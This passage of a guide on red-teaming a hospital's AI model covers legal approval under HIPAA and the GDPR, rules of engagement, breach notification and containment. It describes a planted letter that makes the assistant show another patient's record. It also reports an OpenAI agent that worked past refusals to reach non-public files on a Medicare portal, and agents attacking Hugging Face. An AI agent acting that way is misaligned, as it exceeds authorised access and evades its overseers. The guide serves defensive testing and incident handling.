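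An outside red team that handles PHI for the hospital needs a business associate agreement with the hospital. So does the application vendor, which also needs one with the model's developer if that company handles the records. Each agreement controls how the company may use the data, but it generally can't permit uses that the hospital itself isn't allowed. The vendor therefore can't rely on a contract to run the assistant as permission to test an unrelated product with the hospital's records.

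HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic PHI, already requires hospitals to analyse risks and evaluate their safeguards periodically. In January 2025, HHS proposed a revision that would require vulnerability scans at least every six months and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) at least yearly. The proposal is not binding until HHS issues a final rule, so an approval request should rely on the Security Rule in force on the day of the test. Neither version replaces the privacy analysis, because a duty to test a system does not permit testers to read whatever they find in it.

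### Health data under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, a hospital that uses health data needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing such data. The relevant exceptions are explicit consent, the management of health care systems, and scientific research with safeguards. The last two depend on EU or national law, so a red team can't assume that an argument accepted in one country will be accepted in another.

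Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to test their security regularly, but it doesn't remove the Article 9 ban on processing health data. Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's lens* points out that the GDPR has no specific rule on using personal data in a testing phase. The hospital therefore has to justify the test under the general rules.

Several parts of the GDPR resemble HIPAA. The hospital is usually the "controller," which decides why and how to use the data, while an outside tester or vendor is usually a "processor," which acts on the hospital's instructions under a contract. Data minimisation is roughly equivalent to HIPAA's minimum necessary rule. A HIPAA limited data set would generally still be personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before processing likely to create a high risk, which includes large-scale use of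 health data.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In October 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust sent DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million people, then kept adding to them through a live feed until September 2017. Some messages included clinicians' free-text notes. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Its *Royal Free* (2017) reports that the trust had not adequately informed patients, who would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way.

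The trust had relied on implied consent for direct care, which assumes that patients who come for treatment accept that the staff treating them will share their records. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, rejected that basis in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016) because clinicians were not yet using the app to treat anyone. Powis (2016), the trust's medical director, replied that DeepMind had used patient information only for safety testing before full deployment, in line with good practice. His reply answers a charge that DeepMind used patient data to develop the app, but safety testing isn't treatment either. A red team faces the same problem because its test may protect future patients without helping the people whose records it uses.

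The trust carried out a privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data, according to the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. A research ethics committee also gave approval in November 2015, but Google and DeepMind said in evidence that this covered a wider project called Patient Rescue, which DeepMind later dropped. If so, someone who asked whether the work had ethics approval could have been told "yes" without finding out whether Streams had been approved.

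People still disagree about how much data the testing used. Google's witness said it used data from 200 to 300 patients. Lawyers for Andrew Prismall, who sued on behalf of the whole group, cited a letter from the regulator, the ICO, to argue that it used data from all 1.6 million. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide. If Google is right, the trust handed over more than 5,000 patients' records for each patient whose data DeepMind used in testing. In 2017, the ICO was not persuaded that the transfer was necessary and proportionate. But its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) accepts that clinical testing had required large volumes of data to ensure patient safety. A large request can therefore be legitimate, but the hospital has to justify it before sending the records.

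After the ruling, the trust commissioned an audit from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in 2018 that the trust had not breached confidence. Linklaters' test was whether a reasonable clinician's conscience would be troubled. The National Data Guardian (2018) objected that the test should be the patient's expectations, and the regulator also found the audit's approach inconsistent with accepted thinking. The patient's expectations are the better test for an approver too, because clinicians and testers already know why the work seems worthwhile.

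Prismall's claim failed in 2024, but the judgment doesn't endorse the transfer. His form of group action required each of the 1.6 million patients to have a viable claim, and the judges said they were not ruling on claims individual patients might bring. They also noted that the trust had not used section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows confidential records to be shared without consent in specific circumstances.

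### Who can approve each route

HIPAA requires a hospital to appoint a privacy official but does not specify who must approve a red-team test. The law sets some of the approval roles below, such as the ethics board's role in a waiver, and the rest are a sensible division of work.

| Data and purpose | What the approver needs to see | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | How somebody made them | Red-team lead |
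| De-identified records | The Safe Harbor check or the expert's written analysis | Privacy officer |
| Limited data set | A signed data use agreement | Privacy officer |
| Live PHI for operations | The reason safer data will not do, and agreements with all outside companies | Privacy officer and the executive responsible for the system |
| Live PHI for research | Patients' authorisations, or the board's waiver | Ethics or privacy board, then the hospital |
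| Health data under the GDPR | The Article 6 basis, the Article 9 exception and any impact assessment | A senior executive of the controller, with advice from the data protection officer |

The last row differs from American practice because a data protection officer under the GDPR advises and monitors, and must not have a conflicting role. An officer who decided how the hospital uses data couldn't check those decisions independently. In an NHS hospital, the Caldicott Guardian, a senior person responsible for patient confidentiality, should also take part.

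A red-team lead can't approve the use of real patient data alone because the hospital has the legal duty to patients. A model vendor can't either, because it has a commercial interest in the result and usually holds the records only to carry out the hospital's instructions. An ethics board's approval isn't always enough, since the hospital can still refuse to release its records.

Sometimes the hospital also lacks the authority. The Royal Free shared blood test results for family doctors' patients, and the National Data Guardian pointed out that those doctors were the data controllers. An approver should therefore ask where each part of a record came from.

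### Sending records to an outside model

Red teams often use a second model to write attacks or grade the answers. If the hospital's team sends a transcript with a real record to that model through its developer's interface, another company receives patient data. The agreements that cover the assistant don't automatically cover the second model. The team needs approval for that company and that service, and HIPAA will normally require a business associate agreement too. Columbia University's *Attestation Language* describes a list of AI tools that staff may use with PHI, which is a simple way to manage this.

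De-identified data can have its own restrictions. The research platform PhysioNet distributes MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston, to approved users. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says that the data use agreement forbids sharing access with third parties, including by sending the data through an interface. It strongly recommends running models locally. Confusingly, it also sets conditions for using cloud services: no retention, no training on the data and no human review. It warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough because of logging or caching, and tells researchers to avoid any service they can't fully verify.

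The advice has become stricter. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, provided that researchers opted out of human review, but the 2025 notice endorses no service. One of the stated grounds for opting out was a low likelihood of harmful outputs, which a team that routinely sends attacks could hardly claim.

PhysioNet's licence for MIMIC also limits its use to lawful scientific research, so a company that wants to test a commercial product should ask whether its work qualifies. If the team plants hostile letters in MIMIC records, it creates a derived dataset. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells people to treat derived datasets and models as sensitive and to share them only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement. The person who approves the test should read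 these terms before the team builds anything, because they may prevent the team from sending its best evidence to the vendor.

### A completed request for the hospital

The hospital's testers first asked to try their letter on 200 real patients and to have an outside model grade the answers. The privacy officer sent the request back because neither the real patients nor the outside model was necessary. She and the chief information officer approved this version:

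| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the planted letter make the live assistant show a second patient's record? |
| Why the test copy is not enough | It lacks the live system's permission settings. An administrator has checked those settings, but they do not show whether the assistant will obey the letter. |
| Data | Two synthetic patients in the live system. The letter asks for the second one by record number. |
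| Risk to real patients | The assistant can reach 12,000 real records and may show one by mistake. |
| Legal route | Health care operations: the hospital is checking the security of its own system. Any research study needs a new request. |
| Who may see the output | Two named testers from the outside firm, under a business associate agreement. The vendor and the model's developer process the data under their existing agreements. No other AI service may receive it. |
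| Limits | 20 attempts on 14 October, between 2 pm and 4 pm. The testers stop if any real record appears. |
| Storage | Logs stay on the hospital's server. An administrator removes the synthetic patients the same day. |
| Requested by | Colin Weir, red-team lead |
| Approved by | Judith Marsh, privacy officer, and Anil Rao, chief information officer, on 9 October |
| Not covered | Tests on real patients, further attempts, or telling anyone outside the team about the result |

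## Running a test near patient records and handling unplanned access

The hospital postponed its October test while the vendor updated the assistant. Judith Marsh, the privacy officer, and Anil Rao, the chief information officer, then signed a new request for 22 February 2027 with the same limits: two synthetic patients in the live system, 20 attempts and a two-hour window. Their approval allows the test, but the testers still need rules of engagement for working where 12,000 real records are accessible, including what to do if one appears.

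### What the rules of engagement should contain

American teams can start from the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST publishes as SP 800-115. Its appendices include a template for rules of engagement, with headings for the people involved, the schedule, the target systems, data handling and incident response. The guide is old, but GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a May 2025 contract template for penetration tests of US federal systems, still lists it. The guide predates AI assistants and isn't specific to hospitals, so the team has to add several items that protect patients.

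The rules should first list the systems in scope. The hospital's testers may attack the assistant and its search of patient records, but they may not touch the pharmacy system, the laboratory system or staff email, even if they can reach them through the assistant. The hospital can't give permission to attack computers that belong to somebody else, so the vendor and the model's developer have to agree in writing to any test that reaches theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) similarly excludes systems that a contractor runs, even under an Anthropic web address.

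Each tester gets a new account that has an ordinary ward doctor's permissions and expires at 4 pm. Testing with an administrator's account would prove little, because administrators can open every record anyway. If a tester borrowed a doctor's login, nobody could later tell the tester's activity from the doctor's. Anthropic pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities through its bug bounty and requires them to label their requests with their username, which helps staff distinguish a test from an attack.

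Other hospital software will treat the two synthetic patients as real, so a nurse may look for the patient in bed 14, or the laboratory may chase a missing blood sample. The hospital should therefore keep the synthetic patients out of ward lists, billing and statistics, and give them record numbers from a reserved range. The testers can then recognise a real record by its number without reading the rest. A label such as "TEST PATIENT" would be easier to spot, but the model would also read it and might behave differently.

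This test allows no real records, so it ends as soon as one appears. If a test needs real records, the approvers should set a higher limit in advance. A team can also limit how much of each record it sees. Software can blank out everything in the assistant's answer except the record number, which is enough to show whether the attack worked. The hospital has no such filter, so its testers will see whatever the assistant shows.

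The log should contain the time, the account, the tester's exact words and the ID number of every record the assistant fetched, including those it didn't display. Copying the assistant's answers into the log would create a second collection of patient data, so the hospital keeps them in a separate file that only one administrator can open. The testers can't edit either file.

A clinician on duty must be able to stop the test. Doctors will be using the assistant for real patients during those two hours, and the testers can't judge whether a slow or strange answer on a ward is dangerous. The hospital chooses Dr Martin Kell, the senior doctor on shift, and gives him a phone number that a tester will answer throughout the test. He can stop the test without proving that it caused a problem, but only Marsh and Rao can restart it.

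The rules also need deletion dates and the name of the person responsible. The administrator removes the synthetic patients and, after 30 days, deletes the answers, backups, screen recordings and anything the testers pasted into a chat. If a real record appears, the administrator suspends these deletions until the hospital knows whose record it was and who received it.

### The stop-and-report rule

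Organisations that accept vulnerability reports from outsiders usually require testers who come across personal data to stop, keep only the minimum proof and report what happened. Under CISA's policy template for US federal agencies, testers who encounter sensitive data must stop, notify the agency immediately and not pass the data to anyone else.

The conditions in Anthropic's policy have nearly the same effect as an instruction to stop, though they don't use that word. Researchers must not exploit a vulnerability "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove that such potential vulnerability exists." They may not download or keep any data they collect, and they must report any inadvertent access to data to Anthropic. The company's bug bounty rules of May 2026 repeat these conditions.

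Some organisations don't allow outsiders to test at all. In *Report a cyber security system risk*, Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare and welfare payments, asks people who report a risk to "not test or try to access our systems to check for security risks."

Anthropic's exception covers only inadvertent access. Once a tester has seen a real record, they know what the attack does, so exposing a second one by repeating it would not be an accident. With a language model, it is reasonable to worry that the first result was a fluke, but the hospital's testers can check by repeating the attack in the test copy.

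It can be hard to prove a vulnerability without keeping private data. Anthropic asks for screenshots and screen recordings with a report, and its bug bounty requires a working proof of concept. A screenshot of a stranger's record would be convincing evidence, but keeping it would break the rule against retaining data. For the hospital, the minimum proof is the planted letter, the time of the attempt and the numbers of the records that appeared. If the vendor needs to see a full answer, the team can produce one using synthetic patient records.

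The hospital's testers shouldn't delete everything immediately, because the hospital needs to know whose records they saw to tell those patients. They should leave the evidence with the hospital and delete their own copies once the privacy officer confirms that she has what she needs.

Both of Anthropic's documents exclude jailbreaks and other attacks on its models. Researchers report those to separate email addresses. A red team that attacks a model should therefore put the stop-and-report rule in its own rules of engagement rather than rely on the developer's policy.

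### When an agent reads the records

The rule depends on somebody noticing the first real record. A human tester who sees an unfamiliar record number can stop there. An AI agent that opened one record every two seconds could get through all 12,000 in under seven hours, and this would still be access to patient data even if the team didn't look at the log until the next morning.

A simple program should sit between the record store and the agent and compare each record number with the list of synthetic patients. If a number is not on the list, the program should block the record before the agent receives it, then close the agent's account and alert the person on duty. This can be more reliable than telling the agent to stop when real data appears, which is not enough on its own because the agent may ignore the instruction or fail to tell real patients from realistic synthetic ones.

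This isn't always possible on a live system. The hospital's assistant fetches records itself, and the red team's agent sees only the answer, so the check has to examine each answer before the agent gets it. The team should also run the attempts one at a time with a person watching, which is slow but manageable for 20 attempts. If several agents work in parallel, they need one shared limit, since ten agents each allowed to see one real record can expose ten patients.

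Keeping only the minimum proof is also harder with an agent. Once the agent has read a record, it may copy it into its notes, a summary or a message to another agent, and the company that runs the model may keep a log. The team should end the session, preserve one copy for the hospital and trace the other copies. It shouldn't ask the same agent to write up the incident, because the agent would have to process the record again.

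The agent should also stop when a system refuses a request. A human tester usually understands that a refusal shows the limit of what the hospital has allowed, but an agent may try to get around it. An agent did this on an Australian government website in June 2026.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

OpenAI asked one of its agents to research public spending on medicines in Australia. On 18 June in the US (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent got into non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute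 of Health and Welfare. The Medicare portal also refused some of its requests, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the Medicare incident at the time. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing its models' past behaviour. The review covered billions of agent runs and uncovered the incident on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had a written record of it by 12 August.

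OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the incident and another four to report it. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it during a daily check at 2.12 pm the next day. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

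The choice of address probably made the delay worse. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and explained that its model had used it. But Services Australia tells people to report cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, and not through its own page for security risks. A tester who has reached real data needs to report the flaw and also report the access as an incident, preferably by phone to someone on duty.

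**No public evidence shows that the agent opened any patient's records.** OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and later said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The best reason to believe that no patient records were opened is that researchers use the portal for aggregated figures, and Albanese described it as non-sensitive. OpenAI's review is weaker evidence because the company was investigating itself, and the government has not published its full review.

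First accounts of an incident can also change. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's visits to three other government sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, appeared "entirely normal". Infobae later reported that the state's premier, Chris Minns, had said an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at that bureau. It is unclear whether the two men meant the same visit.

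A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that the incident should not have happened and that OpenAI's response was not good enough. He said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and that this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but it is only one case, and the account comes from the company. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the hearing that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

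The government had already ordered an inquiry. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* on 24 September, asking officials to examine how companies report such incidents, how agencies share information and whether existing offences and penalties are adequate. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer and better protected government site.

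On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a proposed new offence that would apply when a company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

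Australia does not yet require companies to report such incidents, although news reports say it "will require" them to. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the recommendations are for officials to consider reporting deadlines, and that they create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to notify. A hospital has less discretion because health privacy law already sets deadlines.

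### Two real records at the hospital

At 2.47 pm on 22 February, the assistant responds to the testers' 11th attempt with parts of two patients' records. Neither record number is in the reserved range. The testers and the hospital act in this order:

1. The testers stop. They don't scroll down, look up the names or run the attack again.
2. They phone Kell, Marsh and Rao. The administrator disables the test accounts, removes the planted letter and preserves the logs.
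3. Rao and Kell decide whether doctors can keep using the assistant. They turn off its access to outside letters, since the test has just shown that one letter can expose real patients.
4. The administrator looks up the two record numbers and confirms at 3.10 pm that both patients are real.
5. Marsh lists every person and system that received the records, including the two testers, the log, the vendor and the model's developer.
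6. The hospital searches older logs for other answers that contained the wrong patient's record.
7. Marsh gives the facts to whoever will decide whether this is a breach, with the time at which each person learned of it.
8. The testers delete their copies when Marsh tells them to, and confirm in writing that they have done so.

Step 6 matters even though the test seems to explain everything. The test showed two records to two people bound by contract to protect them. If a hostile letter had reached the hospital in January, it might have exposed many more to someone with no such duty, and the hospital would have a second incident with its own deadlines.

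The test doesn't resume that afternoon because the testers have their answer, and any further attempt on the live system needs new patient-data approval.

### Who decides whether it is a breach

The hospital decides whether the access was a breach, because it has the legal duty to notify patients. The red team, its employer and the vendor only supply the facts. The privacy officer would usually make this decision, but here the privacy officer, Marsh, also approved the test, so a finding of "no breach" would suit her. HIPAA doesn't forbid her from deciding, but the hospital would do better to have its compliance officer or lawyer decide. Under the GDPR, the controller decides, with advice from its data protection officer.

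The table gives the deadlines if the hospital has to notify. The GDPR rows apply to the same events at a hospital in the EU or UK.

| Law | Who must hear | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | The two patients | 23 April 2027 (60 days) |
| HIPAA | HHS, for a breach affecting fewer than 500 people | 29 February 2028 (60 days after the end of 2027) |
| GDPR | The data protection regulator | 25 February 2027, 2.47 pm (72 hours) |
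| GDPR | The two patients, if the risk to them is high | No fixed date, but without undue delay |

### Notice under HIPAA

HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule applies to PHI that is readable, as these records were when the assistant displayed them. The hospital must presume that any use or disclosure of such information that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is a breach, and give notice, unless one of three exceptions applies or it can show a low probability that the information was compromised.

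The first exception is the most relevant. It covers unintentional access by a member of the hospital's workforce, or by someone acting under the authority of the hospital or its business associate. It applies only if the person acted in good faith and within that authority, and nobody then uses or discloses the information improperly. The hospital's testers probably qualify because they were working under a business associate agreement, were on attempt 11 of 20 inside the approved window, and stopped at once. If they had made a 21st attempt or pasted the answer into an outside model for grading, the exception would probably not apply.

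Another exception covers accidental disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorised to access PHI. The last exception applies when the hospital believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. That is hard to argue when testers have read the information on a screen and have it in a log.

If no exception applies, the hospital has to assess at least four things: what the records contained and how easily they identify the patients, who received them, whether anyone actually viewed them, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital can more easily show a low probability of compromise if the recipients were two testers who have a duty of confidentiality and have deleted their copies, but this is harder if the records include a psychiatric history with the patient's name on it. The hospital has to document its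 reasoning because it bears the burden of proof.

The 60 days are a maximum. The rule requires notice without unreasonable delay, and a hospital that identified both patients within half an hour would struggle to justify sending a letter in late April. State law may also set an earlier deadline, such as the 15 business days California gives its licensed hospitals. The main exception allows a law enforcement official to ask the hospital to delay notice that would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security.

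The clock starts when the hospital discovers the breach, or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. If an outside red-team firm is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital is treated as knowing what the firm knows, so the 60 days run from 22 February even if the testers don't report the breach until 1 March. If the firm is an independent contractor, the 60 days would run from 1 March to 30 April. The contract should avoid this problem by requiring the testers to phone the hospital the same day they find a breach.

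### Notice under the GDPR

The GDPR's 72-hour period starts when the hospital becomes aware of a breach. European regulators interpret awareness as reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The hospital could argue that it became aware only at 3.10 pm, when the administrator confirmed that the patients were real, but counting from 2.47 pm is safer. An outside firm that acts as a processor must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay.

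The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's good-faith exception, but the hospital need not notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A breach in which two testers with a duty of confidentiality briefly saw two partial records may well meet that test. The hospital must still document the breach and its reasons for not notifying. If step 6 turns up a hostile letter from January, the hospital will probably have to notify the regulator.

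Three days may be too short to search months of logs, but the GDPR lets the hospital report what it knows and send the rest in stages. Although the hospital can also notify late if it explains the delay, it would be better to send a short first report by 25 February that covers the two known records and gives a date for the search results.

The hospital must tell patients directly only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Even then, it need not do so if encryption made the data unreadable to whoever obtained it, or if later action means the high risk is no longer likely. If contacting patients individually would take disproportionate effort, the hospital can make a public announcement instead, but this exception is unlikely to apply when only two patients are affected.

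## Keeping a sensitive finding contained before disclosure

By the evening of 22 February 2027, the hospital knows that the planted letter works on its live system. Nobody has told the vendor yet, and other hospitals still let the same assistant read letters from outside. Until somebody approves a release, the team needs a containment plan that sets out how to keep the letter's planted lines away from people who don't need them.

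### The parts of a containment plan

The plan needs one owner to decide who may learn of the finding and record who has. OpenAI has a security program manager who coordinates disclosures, keeps the records and deals with vendors. Without an owner, ten people can each tell one colleague, and nobody will know that twenty people now have the finding.

The access list should name individuals, because a label like "the IT department" doesn't specify exactly who is included. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets the rules for private mailing lists on which Linux distributions (versions of the Linux operating system, such as Ubuntu) learn of vulnerabilities early. Members may tell only people who will help fix the problem for users or, in rare cases, protect the distribution's most essential systems. They may not even hint at the problem to anyone else. A ward manager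 who asks why the assistant has stopped reading letters wouldn't qualify under these rules, so staff need an agreed answer that doesn't explain the attack.

The owner should also list the machines that hold copies. The letter passed through the vendor's and the model developer's systems during the test, so both companies may have it in their logs even though nobody there knows about the finding.

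The team should encrypt the write-up and keep it in one place, where the owner can see who opened it. Openwall warns that its encrypted lists leave subject lines readable, and a subject line like "Letters can make the assistant show the wrong patient" would give away most of the finding. Openwall also warns that it may publish old messages once an issue is public, so the team should keep patients' details in the hospital's incident file and out of the write-up.

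One person should hold the proof of concept separately, because most people on the access list need to know that outside letters are dangerous but don't need the exact wording of the attack. Openwall lets finders describe a flaw publicly and hold back the exploit for a while, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* promises that developers will not release a working exploit without the finder's consent unless it is already public. An AI tool that searches the shared drive or summarises email could also read the hospital's letter and follow its instructions, so the team should keep the letter in an encrypted archive that those tools can't open.

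The plan should list outside contacts in advance, including a phone number for the vendor's security team, so that an urgent report doesn't go unread for a day, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case. Calling anyone on the list still requires release approval.

An end date stops temporary secrecy from becoming permanent by neglect. On that date, the owner has to lift the restrictions or explain in writing why they should continue.

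Finally, the plan should cover what to do if a copy gets out, if an outsider publishes the same attack or if attackers start using it. Openwall requires a member who leaks information to urgently tell the finder and the mailing list, investigate how far the information spread and explain how they will prevent another leak. This depends on people admitting mistakes quickly, so the hospital shouldn't threaten to punish a tester who reports sending an email to the wrong address.

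### Labels that limit sharing

Many security teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how far recipients may share the information. According to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), incident responders had used the protocol for nearly two decades. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published the current version in August 2022, with four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

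| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The planted letter, for one engineer at the vendor |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The report to the vendor |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning that the vendor may pass to its customers |
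| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Advice to hospital security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The published write-up |

AMBER is easy to misuse because it lets the vendor share the hospital's full report with every client that needs it for protection. Under the *Traffic Light Protocol*, a source must write AMBER+STRICT to keep information inside one organisation. RED can be too narrow, because an engineer who receives a RED report can't show it to the colleague who would write the fix. The hospital could send the report as AMBER+STRICT and the letter separately as RED.

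Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the source may add restrictions, and recipients need the source's explicit permission to share more widely than the label allows. Openwall treats its messages as AMBER but forbids members to tell their clients or the rest of their own organisation. Members also may not ship a fix before disclosure, even an unexplained one, because it could reveal the flaw.

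FIRST also makes the source responsible for making sure recipients understand the label. A doctor probably won't know what AMBER+STRICT means, so the hospital should add a plain sentence such as "Do not show this to anyone outside the hospital." The team still needs encryption because people can ignore a label.

### Pasting details into AI tools

A tester who wants a clearer report may paste the finding into a chatbot. In April 2026, Stanley argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people should not use language models to write fixes or advisories for flaws under embargo. He worried that AI services would train on the prompts and help other users find the same information.

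In *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) went further and said people should assume that using a cloud AI service breaks an embargo. He argued that if people commonly used these services for embargoed findings, attackers would have a strong reason to break into them. He made an exception for models that run locally.

According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman pointed out that these embargoes last at most 14 days, much less than the training cycle of a large model. That answers Stanley's worry about training well, at least for short embargoes, but doesn't address the risk of someone breaking into the service. Neither Stanley nor Bachmeyer cites a real leak through an AI service, so the size of the risk is unknown.

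A cautious team can treat every AI service as an outside recipient and require release approval before sending it the finding. The Linux kernel developers discourage formatted reports partly for a similar reason. People may open them in online viewers, which the kernel documentation describes as unacceptable for a confidential report. If a red team used a cloud model to find the flaw, that model's provider already has the details. The team should record this and avoid giving the details to a second provider.

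### OpenAI's mailing list and the Linux hardware embargo

OpenAI handles its reports about other companies' software through a dedicated mailing list with restricted access. A member of the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product and, if so, brings in the relevant staff. This is sensible, but it means more people know about the finding, and it lets OpenAI protect itself before other users are told. Openwall permits protective changes before disclosure only in rare, extreme cases and wants them to reveal as little as possible. OpenAI's policy lets it tell bodies such as CISA without the vendor's consent, but has no procedure for a leak from its own list.

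The Linux developers have a more detailed procedure for flaws in processors and other hardware. Flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre usually affect every operating system, so competing companies have to develop fixes together in secret. Companies normally sign non-disclosure agreements, but the kernel community isn't a formal body, so it can't sign one. Slides from Kernel Recipes (2019), a developers' conference, complain that lawyers controlled disclosure and that bringing in experts was painful.

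Under the process in the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*, the security team creates an encrypted mailing list for each incident. It also gives the finder the names of the first experts to be told, who must agree to a memorandum of understanding. The list software decrypts each message and encrypts it again for every subscriber. Participants may not discuss the issue elsewhere or use shared resources, such as an employer's build system, to work on the fix.

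The developers can add experts at any time. If a new expert's employer is not already on the finder's list of informed organisations, the finder has five working days to object, and silence counts as agreement. This avoids delays, but the hospital shouldn't treat silence as agreement for release approval, which requires recorded permission.

Anyone who breaks the rules immediately loses access and is excluded from future incidents. The documentation calls this a "highly effective deterrent" but gives no figures. Exclusion probably matters a lot to someone whose career depends on Linux. An outside tester who may never work for the hospital again has less to lose, so the hospital also needs a contract.

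The documentation also states that the Linux Foundation's IT staff could technically read the messages, although their employment contracts require them to keep the information confidential. A hospital has the same problem with its own IT administrators and should include them on its list of people with access.

### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries, including findings whose details the company still keeps private. For those, the ledger shows a hash, a fixed-length string calculated from a document using a public formula.

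Anthropic uses a formula called SHA-3-512, which turns any document into a 512-bit hash, usually written as 128 letters and digits. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the document from its hash, or to construct two documents with the same hash.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure, which works as follows:

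1. Anthropic puts the finding in a file, with fields for the affected project, the location of the flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it. The file has a fixed format because even an extra space would change the hash.
2. The file contains a separate hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic can later publish the file without publishing the proof of concept itself.
3. Anthropic calculates the hash of the whole file and adds it to the ledger, along with a date.
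4. After Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer, the ledger adds the discovery date and severity ratings. It still doesn't name the project.
5. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file.
6. Anyone can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic has not changed the file since it made the commitment.

Suppose a journalist saved a copy of the ledger in June and Anthropic published the matching file in October. The journalist could be confident that the file existed in June, even though nobody outside Anthropic could have read it from the ledger. The saved copy matters because the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date Anthropic calculated or listed the hash.

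The match doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since a mistaken report would match its hash too. It also doesn't show who found the flaw first, whether attackers knew of it, or whether a company has listed everything it found. Anthropic never removes a hash, which makes it harder to drop an embarrassing entry quietly. But if it withdraws the published details of a finding, it also withholds the file, so new readers can't check the match.

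A hash can also reveal the contents of a short or predictable document. If the hospital hashed a single sentence about letters and patient records, someone who suspected the flaw could hash likely sentences until one matched. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this, as long as the team keeps the number secret until it discloses the document.

The ledger makes a secret programme easier to check later, but it doesn't protect the original files. The hospital has little reason to run a public ledger for one finding. It could give a hash to its lawyer, who would record the date in case anyone later disputed when the team made the discovery.

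### The Dirty Frag embargo

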